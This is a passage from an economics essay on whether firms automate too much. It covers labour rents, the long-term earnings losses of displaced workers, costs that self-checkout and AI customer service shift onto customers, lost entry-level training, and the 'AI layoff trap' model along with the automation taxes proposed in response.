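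Acemoglu told Dizikes that managers can cut costs while reducing productivity, and that how firms automate is "all a choice, 100 percent". His model gives good support for the idea that the most profitable use of automation can differ from the best one overall, but little evidence about whether firms have room to choose. In the model every firm minimises its costs, and a factory owner who keeps the $135 worker gives up $15 a day, which the owner may not be able to afford if rivals buy the machine and cut their prices.

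### Objections to the theory

The output losses depend on rents that don't adjust. If workers threatened by a machine accepted a pay cut just large enough to keep their jobs, they would lose money but the country would lose no output. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this exception, but reply that their results need rents to be only partly rigid and that two methods gave similar answers. One method picks up any loss of high pay within a group, while the other counts only moves out of high-rent jobs. If workers had mostly kept their jobs at lower pay, the first estimate should be much larger than the second. The first is 37 per cent and the second is 20 to 45 per cent, which is reassuring but not precise.

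Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation doesn't remove the distortion even when rents come at other people's expense. For example, a licence may keep a job's pay at $135 by shutting out people who would happily do it for $100. Automating the job uses $120 of resources where $100 of labour would do, and the excluded workers are still excluded. Admitting them would be cheaper than using the machine.

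Customers gain something if the price falls from $135 to $120, because some will buy who didn't before. But each extra sale is worth, on average, about $7.50 more than it costs. Making up for $20 lost on each of 100 existing jobs would take nearly 270 extra sales, far more than an 11 per cent price cut could normally bring. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness, since people who think a rent was undeserved may not mind if it goes to customers.

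The machine's price may also be higher than the cost of supplying it. Suppose its maker has few competitors and spends only $90 a day to supply the $120 machine. The maker then gains $30, the owner gains $15, and the worker loses $35, so the country is $10 better off. The model assumes that machines sell at cost, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave sellers' market power to later work.

Some of the extra pay may be compensation for bad working conditions rather than rent. If the factory pays $135 because its fumes make the work $35 a day worse than the alternative, the displaced worker loses nothing and the machine is a good idea. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for this with a 1977 survey of working conditions, but the survey gives only an average for each industry, so the adjustment is the same for a foundry's furnace crew and its clerks. Their evidence on quitting is more convincing, because automation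 moved workers out of jobs that people rarely quit, and people have no special reason to stay in a job whose pay only makes up for its unpleasantness. Converting quit rates into percentages of pay is less reliable, because the conversion uses the same pay gaps between industries that the quit rates are meant to check.

Higher pay could also reflect skill. The best evidence on this is the pay cuts that some 37,000 displaced workers took, since each cut is measured for the same person before and after. These cuts imply a rent of about 20 per cent, the lowest of the estimates, and even that may be too high if people who needed work quickly took a poor job for a while. The lower end of the published range, an offset of around 60 per cent, is therefore better supported.

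### Other explanations for the same wage losses

Between 60 and 80 per cent of the lost rents date from the 1980s. From 1990 to 2016, the extra losses in the upper part of each group's pay range are too small to distinguish from zero, although exposed workers were still moving into lower-rent jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms automated the highest-rent jobs first. But the 1980s also brought a deep recession, shrinking unions and more competition from imports. The pattern holds after they control for falling union membership and the minimum wage, though statistical controls cannot fully separate the effects of events that hit the same factories in the same years.

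Their measure of automation is open to a similar doubt because it relies on comparing falls in the labour share across industries. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a review of research on that fall, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) warn about such comparisons. They add that the published explanations together account for the fall many times over, so some must include effects that belong to others. The industry evidence on rents is also weaker than it first looks. Industries with higher rents did automate more, as the theory predicts, but once Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for differences between manufacturing and other industries, the link is statistically significant on only one of their four measures.

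*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) offers a reason other than rents for firms to automate mid-level work. Where low-skilled labour is cheap and machines for simple tasks are expensive, firms profit from automating the tasks in the middle. That could explain why workers in the middle of the pay scale lost the most, but not why those who lost their tasks moved into jobs that people are quicker to quit.

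The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that strengthened employers, and little of it to technology. Workers can lose rents without automation, as they did in Denmark under managers who had graduated from business school. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures also leave room for other causes, since automation explains between a third and two-thirds of the differences in how far groups moved out of high-rent jobs, depending on the measure.

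### Whether AI will target the same jobs

The American data end in 2016 and cover only the automation of routine work, so they can't show whether AI replaces workers who earn rents. *Automation and Polarization* (2026), an LMU Munich interview with Loebbing, raises the possibility that AI will change which workers are most exposed. If graduates are now more exposed, the older evidence is little help. The estimated rent in graduates' automated jobs is 38 per cent, close to the figure for everyone else, but the margin of error is wide enough to include zero.

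AI may waste less than earlier machines where it is very cheap. If a system could do the $135 job equally well for $10 a day, the worker would still lose $35, but the owner would gain $125 and output would rise by $90. The risk of waste is greater where AI needs so much checking and correcting that it costs nearly as much as the person it replaces.

The fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI doesn't look much like an attempt to cut rents. In the patent study, the extra pay went to established employees while new hires' starting pay didn't change, so a firm trying to cut rents would probably start with its senior staff. But a 23-year-old developer may also earn far more than other people that age, and some of that difference may be rent. Settling the question would take records of which jobs firms gave to AI and what the people who had held them earned afterwards.

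AI could also remove a rent without replacing the worker. Suppose monitoring software lets the factory owner catch 90% of slackers instead of half. The lowest wage that makes honest work worthwhile then falls from $135 to about $104. If the software costs $10 a day, the owner gains $21 and the worker loses $31 for doing the same work. The old wage had kept the number of these jobs too low, so the lower wage might lead the owner to hire more people, which would raise output, but the new jobs would no longer pay much more than jobs elsewhere.

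## Costs moved to displaced workers, customers and the public

Real workers who lose their jobs to automation can be out of work for months, and some never earn as much again. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the factory worker who lost a $135 job to a $120 machine was earning $100 elsewhere by the next day, and the repair shop's five dismissed workers found new jobs just as quickly. Customers and taxpayers can lose too. An externalised cost is a cost of a firm's decision that falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts.

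### Transfers and real losses

Some of what these people lose goes to someone else. The $250 a day that the five dismissed repair workers lost in use A was a transfer, because the owner gained it. In a real loss, nobody else gains what was lost.

Suppose the five need 60 working days to find their $150 jobs. Until then they lose $1,000 a day in wages, which is still a transfer because the owner saves the same amount. But the $750 worth of work they could have done elsewhere each day is lost to everyone. The total gain of $550 a day becomes a loss of $200, the cost of a tool that has so far produced nothing extra. Over 60 days the loss comes to $12,000, and it takes another 22 working days after the workers find jobs to make it up. If they never worked again, the $200 daily loss would continue for as long as the shop used the tool. The owner gains $800 a day in every case.

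These figures overstate the loss a little because free time is worth something. If each of the five valued a day off at $40, the $200 loss would disappear, but people looking for work seldom value their free time that much.

Skill can be wasted in the same way. Suppose a repairer who knows which customer owns which machine moves to a job where that knowledge is useless. If the new job pays $130 instead of $150 as a result, the total gain from use A drops to $450 a day. Under use B, the repairer would still be using that knowledge.

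A loss is a transfer, rather than a cost to the country, if someone else ends up with what the person lost. A transfer from workers to an owner may be unfair, but it doesn't make the country poorer. A cost stops being external once the firm has to bear it, whether through severance pay, lost business or a court order.

### How long a lost job affects pay

Most research on displaced workers follows the method of Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), which compared the earnings of people who left struggling firms with those of similar people who kept their jobs. Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left such firms lost 25 per cent of their annual pay in the long run, and the losses began before they left.

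Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when it cut at least 30 per cent of its staff. Over the next 20 years, with future pay discounted at 5 per cent a year, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

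In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) found smaller but still large earnings losses in Sweden after workplaces closed.

| Workers who lost their jobs | Loss of earnings at first | Loss of earnings later |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, early 1980s | More than 50% | 30% after five years |
| American men, in recessions | 39% | 15–20% after 10 to 20 years |
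| American men, in expansions | 25% | About 10% after 10 to 20 years |
| Sweden | 24% | About 8% after 10 years |

These figures cover the layoffs that do the most harm. Davis and von Wachter point out that American employers lay off about 7 per cent of their workers every quarter, and that many of those layoffs, perhaps most, involve little hardship.

The averages also combine very different losses. In Sweden, the tenth of workers whom the researchers predicted would do worst lost almost half their earnings, about eight times as much as the tenth who did best. Older and less educated workers lost more, and the worst-hit lost earnings mostly because they were not working at all. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) covers every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was about three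 months' pay, and roughly a quarter of workers ended up ahead of similar people who had kept their jobs. A minority with catastrophic losses raised the average loss. In American research that Davis and von Wachter cite, the typical worker lost about as much as the average. The German study covers all firm closures, whereas the main American one leaves out employers with fewer than 50 people, which may explain part of the difference.

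None of these studies isolates job losses caused by technology. Economists at Goldman Sachs tried to do so by following more than 20,000 Americans and identifying those who had lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that these workers' real earnings over the next 10 years grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer to find work. Those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. But workers who were young, urban or college-educated lost about half as much as the others.

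Part of what displaced workers lose is the pay premium they received from a generous employer. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, estimate that this premium accounts for 17 per cent of the earnings lost by people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* puts the share at 24 per cent in Ohio, and at up to half for people laid off from manufacturing. Losing the premium doesn't make workers less productive, so this part of their loss is the most likely to be a transfer to others.

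Much of the rest probably arises because people produce less than they used to. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. New vacancies in the worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to an occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less.

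### Why automation can happen too fast

Displaced workers' earnings usually recover partly. Workers who could borrow against those later earnings would not have to cut their spending much in the meantime, but few lenders will make such a loan to someone without a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that when displaced workers can't borrow, firms automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

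In a simplified example, automating a little sooner costs a worker $1,000 this year and raises her pay by $1,100 next year, when she will have moved to an occupation that the machines have made more productive. With a loan at 5 per cent, she could borrow $1,000, repay $1,050 and come out $50 ahead. If she can't borrow, she has to spend $1,000 less this year. If she is also behind on the rent, she might give up $1.30 next year to have a dollar now. The $1,100 is then worth only about $850 to her, so automating sooner makes her worse off. The firm uses the 5 per cent rate to compare the two years, so her need for money now doesn't affect its decision.

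For displaced workers who can't borrow, slower automation works like a loan. It leaves them with more income early on, when they need it most, and less later. In the basic version of their model, Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can help displaced workers without hurting anyone else by taxing automation and influencing how workers move between jobs. The tax is needed only while workers are changing jobs.

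Their detailed model, fitted to American wages since 1980, gives a more modest result. Without intervention, firms take 16 years to complete half of the eventual automation. The best policy extends this to 22 years, with a tax that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent.

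The argument depends on governments not compensating displaced workers directly. Matching the tax's benefit to them would take payments of about $20,000 per worker, which Beraja and Zorzi say is far more than the United States budgets for such help. Research supports the idea that job loss is worse for people without savings. A Brookings analysis of how well Americans could adapt to AI cites a 2008 study by the economist Raj Chetty, in which people with savings spent longer looking for work and found jobs that suited them better.

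*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models retraining as another bottleneck, because a country can retrain only so many people a year. If a region can retrain at most 1,000 workers a year, and someone with no queue ahead needs a year on average, the paper's formula implies that 632 people a year finish when 1,000 are in the system, and each spends about 1.6 years there. With 3,000 in the system, 950 finish a year and each spends about 3.2 years. Each person who joins therefore slows down everybody else, and the employer who displaced them doesn't pay for that delay.

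Levy Yeyati compares two economies that end up with the same amount of automation. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of that total, and the other takes 4.4 years. In the slower economy, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, typically for disability benefits or early retirement, compared with 26 per cent in the faster one. At the peak of the slower transition, each extra displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. The faster transition is worth its cost only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent, counting the value of free time to those who stop working.

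His figures imply that automation eventually takes over about 35 per cent of all work, and that the faster economy displaces nearly 9 per cent of its workforce in the peak year. Nothing like that has happened as of 2026, so the model is a warning about the speed of automation. He also holds retraining capacity fixed, although governments could pay for more places.

### Customers at the checkout

Checking out takes time whoever does the scanning, so self-checkout takes more of a shopper's time only when it is slower than using a cashier. With five items, a shopper might take two minutes at a machine, compared with four at a staffed till, including three in the queue. With a full trolley, they might need 10 minutes at the machine and seven with the cashier. If the shop keeps both kinds of till open, most people will choose whichever suits them, and those who pick the machine presumably gain.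 The harm comes when the shop closes the staffed tills. Nusrat and Huang (2024), in *Feeling Rewarded and Entitled to Be Served*, found that customers felt more loyal to a shop after a staffed checkout, especially when they had bought a lot.

Self-checkout also makes theft and mistakes easier. Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, found in *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) that a shop where 55 to 60 per cent of transactions go through self-checkout can expect its stock losses to be 31 per cent higher. In a 2023 survey of American shoppers by the loan marketplace LendingTree, 15 per cent of those who used self-checkout admitted stealing and 21 per cent said they had taken something by accident. Theft transfers goods from the shop to the thief, and honest customers may cover the loss through higher prices. Spending on guards, cameras and exit gates is a cost to the economy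 as a whole, because it uses up labour and equipment.

Mistakes at self-checkout can be worse for the customer than for the shop. In 2016 Walmart staff in Alabama stopped Lesleigh Nurse over $48 of groceries that she said she had paid for. The criminal case against her collapsed, but Walmart's lawyers then demanded $200 from her. A jury awarded her $2.1 million in 2021.

Shops respond to costs that they bear themselves. The discount chain Dollar General, for example, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in 2024, largely because of missing stock. Shops' accounts don't record the time customers lose, so managers learn about it only if customers complain or shop elsewhere.

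### Phone menus and AI support agents

A company replaces the staff who answer its phones with an automated system and saves $3 a call, but each caller loses 10 minutes. The change is a net loss if callers value their time at more than $18 an hour, because 10 minutes is then worth more than $3. In general, the break-even hourly value is 60 times the saving per call in dollars, divided by the minutes lost per call.

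The US Department of Transportation values an hour of personal travel at half the median household's hourly income, or about $20, when it assesses new roads. At that rate, the caller's ten lost minutes are worth $3.33, which is 33 cents more than the change saves. The department values waiting time at the full hourly income, about $40, which raises the caller's loss to $6.67 and the net loss to $3.67 per call.

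Competition may force the company to pass the $3 it saves per call on to customers through lower prices. If one customer in 10 has a problem with a purchase and calls in a year, every customer saves 30 cents, but the one who calls loses 10 minutes.

Some callers save time, however. Suppose callers normally wait eight minutes for a person, and the software answers some of them at once but holds up the rest for 20 minutes before they join the same queue. If it succeeds with 70 callers in 100, callers lose a total of 40 minutes, worth about $13, while the company saves $210. If it succeeds with 50, they lose 10 hours, worth $200, and the company saves $150. In this example, the software has to resolve about 54 per cent of calls before the company's savings exceed the callers' losses. Better AI could easily turn a harmful system into a useful one, but the company saves money at any success rate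 above zero.

A company may even profit from delaying customers who complain. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm that makes callers with a complaint go through a first level of support that cannot pay refunds. Some callers give up, and the firm keeps the money. The unpaid refunds are a transfer from customers to the firm, but the time every caller spends at the first level is a net loss.

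Britain's National Audit Office found in 2024 that people calling the tax authority had spent a combined 798 years, or about 7 million hours, on hold in 2022–23, more than twice as long as three years earlier. The authority had been moving taxpayers to online services and employing fewer advisers, but people kept calling. Their waiting time does not appear as a cost in the authority's budget.

Chatbots have brought similar complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) reported that about 37 per cent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and that a chatbot saved banks about 70 cents each time. If a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, losing more than about two minutes outweighs the bank's saving. The bureau described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful replies, unable to reach a person. It warned that a bank could break the law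 if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64 per cent said they would rather companies didn't use AI in customer service. Both the report and the survey predate today's much more capable systems.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a court can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the discount couldn't be claimed after travel, and the airline refused the claim. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline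 to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it took 15 months to win. Most customers wouldn't pursue a few hundred dollars for that long, so companies still avoid most of the cost of such mistakes.

AI can also improve customer service, as it did at the software company where an assistant suggested replies to human agents. But because those agents still handled the conversations, the case is poor evidence about systems that replace them.

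### Taxes and benefits

An American worker and employer together pay 15.3 per cent of most wages in payroll tax, which funds pensions and health care for older people. While the repair shop's five workers are unemployed, the government loses $153 a day in payroll tax. If the shop pays corporate tax at 21 per cent, however, its extra profit brings in $168 a day. Public revenue may therefore not fall much when automation moves income from wages to profits, although the money for pensions shrinks and the government loses income tax on the wages.

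Layoffs increase what taxpayers spend on unemployment benefits. At $100 a day each, the five workers would receive $500 a day. This transfer reduces the workers' losses by the same amount, so adding it to their lost wages would count the money twice. American employers repay some of the benefits because states charge higher unemployment tax to firms that lay off more people, but most states cap the rate. In Sweden, benefits and taxes still protect the worst-hit workers more than others, but Athey and colleagues find that this protection has weakened over time.

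Job loss has other effects that don't appear in a government's unemployment budget. Davis and von Wachter cite research linking it to worse health and earlier death among workers, and to lower educational achievement among their children. Displaced workers also spend less at other businesses, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this loss.

Automation also affects some people who never lose a job. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) find in *Robotization and occupational mobility* that Americans have become much less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. People who expect to earn less over their lives invest less in housing and education, and are more likely to support populist politicians.

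### Fewer places to learn a trade

The routine work beginners do often covers the cost of training them. Suppose a new software developer costs a firm $80,000 a year and spends two years writing simple code worth $80,000 a year. The firm breaks even, and the developer learns the trade. If AI can write the same code for $10,000 a year, hiring her costs the firm $70,000 a year more than using the AI, or $140,000 by the time she is trained. Her training might let her produce $30,000 more a year for 30 years, which is worth about $460,000 today at 5 per cent interest. But any employer who wants that skill will have to pay her for it, so the firm that trained her gets little of its $140,000 back.

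A beginner could pay for her own training by accepting $10,000 a year until she has learned the job. Few 22-year-olds could live on that, and most could not borrow enough to make up the difference. The borrowing problem that slows displaced workers' recovery therefore also stops beginners from paying for their training. Employers who would have hired them later lose too.

The latest payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are consistent with this. The shortfall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way. Employment of young workers fell in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on know-how gained through practice. If that pattern continues, firms will need experienced workers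 more, but fewer young people will get the practice to become experienced.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and computer jobs, or account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it is smaller in national surveys, and employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu found that counting young graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but the total was no higher than usual in summer 2026.

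A shortage of experienced staff could not show up in the data yet, because people who would have started in 2024 would only now be finishing their training. AI could also make training cheaper. Novices gained most from the assistant at the software company, so a beginner who uses AI might become useful in one year instead of two.

### Weighing the losses against the gain

Every labour-saving technology displaces somebody, including those that made cloth and food cheap, so displacement alone is no reason to reject one. The workers' losses have to be compared with the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a machine saves 30 per cent of a job's cost, which on a $50,000 job is $15,000 a year. If the worker loses $70,000 in all, the saving takes about five and a half years to cover the loss. If the machine saves only 5 per cent, the saving is worth about $31,000 over 20 years and never covers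 the loss. This calculation leaves out the people who would have held the job after the worker retired, and any gain to customers who buy more at a lower price.

Many workers whose jobs AI could affect are also well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores. Another 6.1 million, about 4 per cent of the workforce, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

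An excellence-maximising use can also impose these costs if the extra sales come from a rival whose staff then lose their jobs. The expanding owner has no more reason to count their losses than the cost-cutting owner had to count those of the five.

Workers also lose more when they are laid off in a downturn. A worker laid off when unemployment is above 8 per cent loses about $140,000 instead of $70,000, and the machine that saves $15,000 a year then takes nearly 13 years to cover the loss. Goldman's economists find that firms shed routine jobs disproportionately in downturns.

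## When every firm cuts jobs and customers lose income

Displaced workers spend less. If only one firm cuts jobs, it loses few sales, because few of its customers are its own former workers. If every firm cuts jobs at once, each loses sales because of the others' layoffs. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University model this in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a working paper dated March 2026. They conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their owners.

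### Five firms and their customers

Suppose five firms sell the same product. Each has 1,000 workers, and each worker does one task, makes one unit a day and earns a daily wage, w, of $100. An AI system can do the task for c = $30 a day, so replacing a worker saves s = w − c = $70 a day. Fitting the AI into the firm's operations adds a cost, which rises with each task automated because each is harder to fit in than the last. The number k sets how quickly this cost rises. If k equals the wage, the added cost is almost nothing for the first worker replaced, $50 a day for the 500th and $100 a day for the last.

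A replaced worker loses a wage w of $100 a day but gets back a fraction η (eta), here 0.30, through a new job or benefits, and so is $70 a day poorer. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income, here 0.5, on this industry's product, so the industry loses $35 of sales a day for each worker replaced. In symbols, the lost spending is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The N firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that replaces a worker loses ℓ/N, or $7, and its four rivals lose the other $28 between them.

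Let α be the fraction of its workers that a firm replaces. Replacing one more worker is profitable as long as the saving, s, is larger than the extra cost of fitting in the AI, kα, plus the firm's own lost sales, ℓ/N. The firm therefore stops at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k, which with these figures is (70 − 7)/100, or 63 per cent. If the five owners decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, or 35 per cent.

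| Each firm, dollars a day | No AI | Best for all owners | Five competing firms | Very many competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers replaced | 0 | 350 | 630 | 700 |
| Saving on wages | 0 | 24,500 | 44,100 | 49,000 |
| Cost of fitting in the AI | 0 | 6,125 | 19,845 | 24,500 |
| Lost sales | 0 | 12,250 | 22,050 | 24,500 |
| Change in profit | 0 | +6,125 | +2,205 | 0 |
| Income of its original workers | 100,000 | 75,500 | 55,900 | 51,000 |

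The five competing firms still earn more than they did without AI, but they gain only about a third of what they could have. With very many firms the gain disappears, though it is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen. Workers and owners are both worse off than they would be at 35 per cent, so Falk and Tsoukalas describe the difference as a loss to both, not a transfer from one to the other.

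Owners can also end up worse off than if AI had never existed. Suppose the AI costs $80 a task and takes no effort to integrate. Each firm saves $20 by replacing a worker and loses only $7 of its own sales, so it replaces all 1,000 of its workers. But each replacement costs the industry $35 in sales, so when every firm does this, each ends up $15 a day poorer for each job it cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. It arises here because the AI saves so little, as with so-so automation.

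### Why foresight doesn't help

A firm that stopped at 35 per cent while its four rivals went to 63 would give up $3,920 a day, and each rival would gain $1,960 a day. The firm's best choice is 63 per cent whatever its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whichever level it chooses. Owners will therefore choose 63 per cent even if they foresee the consequences exactly. An owner who wants to keep more staff has to accept a lower profit, which seriously weakens the idea that firms have real room to choose.

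More competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and the best rate for all owners, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. In the model, two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent of tasks and ten would each automate 66.5 per cent, while the best rate for all owners would remain 35 per cent. A monopolist has no gap because all the lost sales are its own. This is a weak argument for monopoly, because output is fixed in the model, so a monopolist can't sell less at a higher price as monopolists usually do.

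Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, argues that the paper restates Karl Marx's account of how competition forces each firm to act in ways that harm all of them. The model adds a way to calculate the size of the damage and a tax that would prevent it.

### Six policies

Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against the automation rate that is best for all owners. They leave out workers' welfare so that any case for intervention rests on owners' losses. The table applies their formulas to the five firms.

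| Policy | Firms automate | Best for all owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.30 to 0.65 | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Workers receive half of profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the five firms agree to hold back | 42% (the fifth firm: 63%) | 35% |
| Tax on capital income | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax of $28 a day on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

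Retraining halves the gap, but mostly by making more automation worthwhile. Workers who find good new jobs keep spending, so replacing them does less harm. The gap closes completely only if displaced workers recover all their income. If they earned more than before, firms would automate too little, because each would get only a fifth of the extra sales.

Profit-sharing gives money to workers, who spend half of it in the industry. Even giving them all the profits would therefore bring the rate down only to 58 per cent. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because each dollar it shared would bring back only 10 cents in sales.

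An agreement among firms to limit automation would address the harm that each firm's job cuts do to other firms' sales. It would work fully only if every firm joined, but each member would earn more by secretly breaking it, and firms can't easily check how much their rivals have automated. Workers could bargain for severance pay, which would reduce the harm, but they have no reason to negotiate over sales lost by other companies.

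A tax on capital income takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level does not change. A basic income adds the same amount to each firm's sales whether or not the firm replaces workers, so it raises living standards without changing how much firms automate. It might widen the gap if higher profits attracted new firms.

The tax per task works because it charges each firm for the $28 of sales that its rivals lose. In general it equals ℓ(1 − 1/N). Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. Each firm would replace 350 workers and pay $9,800 a day, which is more than the $6,125 it gains from the AI. Owners would gain overall only if the government returned the money to them in equal shares, however much each firm had automated. Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer that the government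 spend it on the displaced workers. If the money paid for retraining that raised η to 0.65, the right tax would fall to $14.

A tax on automation would be difficult to collect. Tax authorities would have to decide what counts as an automated task, and most American firms that use AI say it only helps their workers with tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and purchases of AI would give a good enough measure, but acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. The United States tax system currently favours automation, taxing labour at 25.5 per cent and software and equipment at 5 per cent, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

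The paper's claim about the tax has softened. The March abstract said only an automation tax could eliminate the problem. The abstract Ganz quotes in August drops "only", and the 20 November version says the other remedies "need not eliminate" it.

### Where the saved money goes

Hardly anyone spends half their income on one industry's product. If λ were 0.05, the five firms would automate 69 per cent of tasks against a best rate of 66.5 per cent, and the problem would be trivial. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the damage, because displaced workers cut their spending everywhere. That is a fair reply, so the example makes most sense as a picture of the whole economy.

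But in a whole economy, the money that workers lose goes to someone else. Of each $100 wage, $30 goes to the AI supplier, which pays its own staff, shareholders and chipmakers. The rest goes to the firm's owners and to whoever integrates the AI. Total spending falls only because these recipients are richer and save more of each extra dollar. If workers would have spent 90 cents of a dollar and the new recipients spend 50, spending falls by 40 cents.

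The main version of the model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. In an extension, they spend part of their profits there. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, the five firms would automate 58 per cent of tasks, still well above 35 per cent. The gap remains partly because payments for AI and for integrating it leave the industry.

Household savings can also pay for investment. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices adjust freely and savings become productive capital. Even then, automation can reduce long-run consumption if it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining harder, makes existing equipment obsolete and sends its profits to a few owners. With larger productivity gains and broader ownership, consumption rises. Bayraktar interprets American data as placing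 the country near the boundary between these outcomes. The paper describes the case in which consumption falls as a stress test, and it compares long-run outcomes without modelling the years in between.

The argument that job cuts reduce spending is stronger for a single city or region, because money can leave it. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) considers local firms, such as law practices and design studios, that either keep a team of specialists working with AI or replace the team. Suppose a team costs $100 a day and its members spend 80 cents of each dollar they earn on local services. A firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying its AI supplier. A firm without one keeps 50 cents because it relies more on AI and offers a less valuable service.

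If every firm keeps its team, each sells $300 a day and earns $170. A firm that dismissed its team would earn only $150. If every firm dismisses its team, each firm's sales fall to $220 and it earns $110. A firm that then rebuilt its team would earn $98. In both cases a firm would earn less by switching alone, so either situation can persist, although every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams.

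This changes how long the policy must last. In the layoff trap model, firms want to automate whatever the others do, so the tax has to last as long as displaced workers remain financially worse off. Banerjee and Wang show that a temporary payment from automated firms to those with teams is enough, because firms will keep their teams without it once most firms have them. Beliefs also matter in their model, unlike in the layoff trap model. Firms that expect local demand to hold up have good reason to keep their staff, and if enough of them do, demand does hold up. The result depends on customers paying enough extra for the human team's work, which better AI could change.

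### Lower prices

Falk and Tsoukalas cite a widely read scenario from February 2026 in which layoffs reduce spending, lower spending leads to more layoffs, and nothing naturally stops the cycle. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* responds that falling prices would stop it, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. It also points out that GDP can't keep rising while every kind of spending falls, because GDP is the sum of that spending.

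Prices fall in the layoff-trap model. If customers from outside the industry spend $70,000 a day at each firm and its workers spend $50,000, each firm sells its 1,000 units for $120 each. When five competing firms have automated 63 per cent of their tasks, workers have $27,950 to spend and the price drops to $97.95. Each firm still sells all 1,000 units, but workers buy 285 of them instead of 417, and the outside customers get 715 instead of 583 for the same $70,000.

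Each firm's $22,050 of lost sales is therefore money that buyers no longer have to pay for the same goods. Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain because they count only owners' profits and workers' incomes in dollars. In their version where AI also raises output, each firm automates more to take customers from its rivals, these efforts cancel out, and the gap between the actual and best rates of automation widens. They concede that their measure understates what people gain in this version, because each dollar buys more goods. It also understates what people gain in the basic model.

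This weakens the claim that over-automation is pure waste. The cost of fitting AI into less and less suitable tasks is a real loss, and so is the lost time of people who can't find work, but much of the owners' loss is a gain to customers. The claim is stronger if prices fall slowly, because firms that can't sell their output at the old price will make less of it and dismiss more people, as they do in a recession.

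### How quickly workers find new jobs

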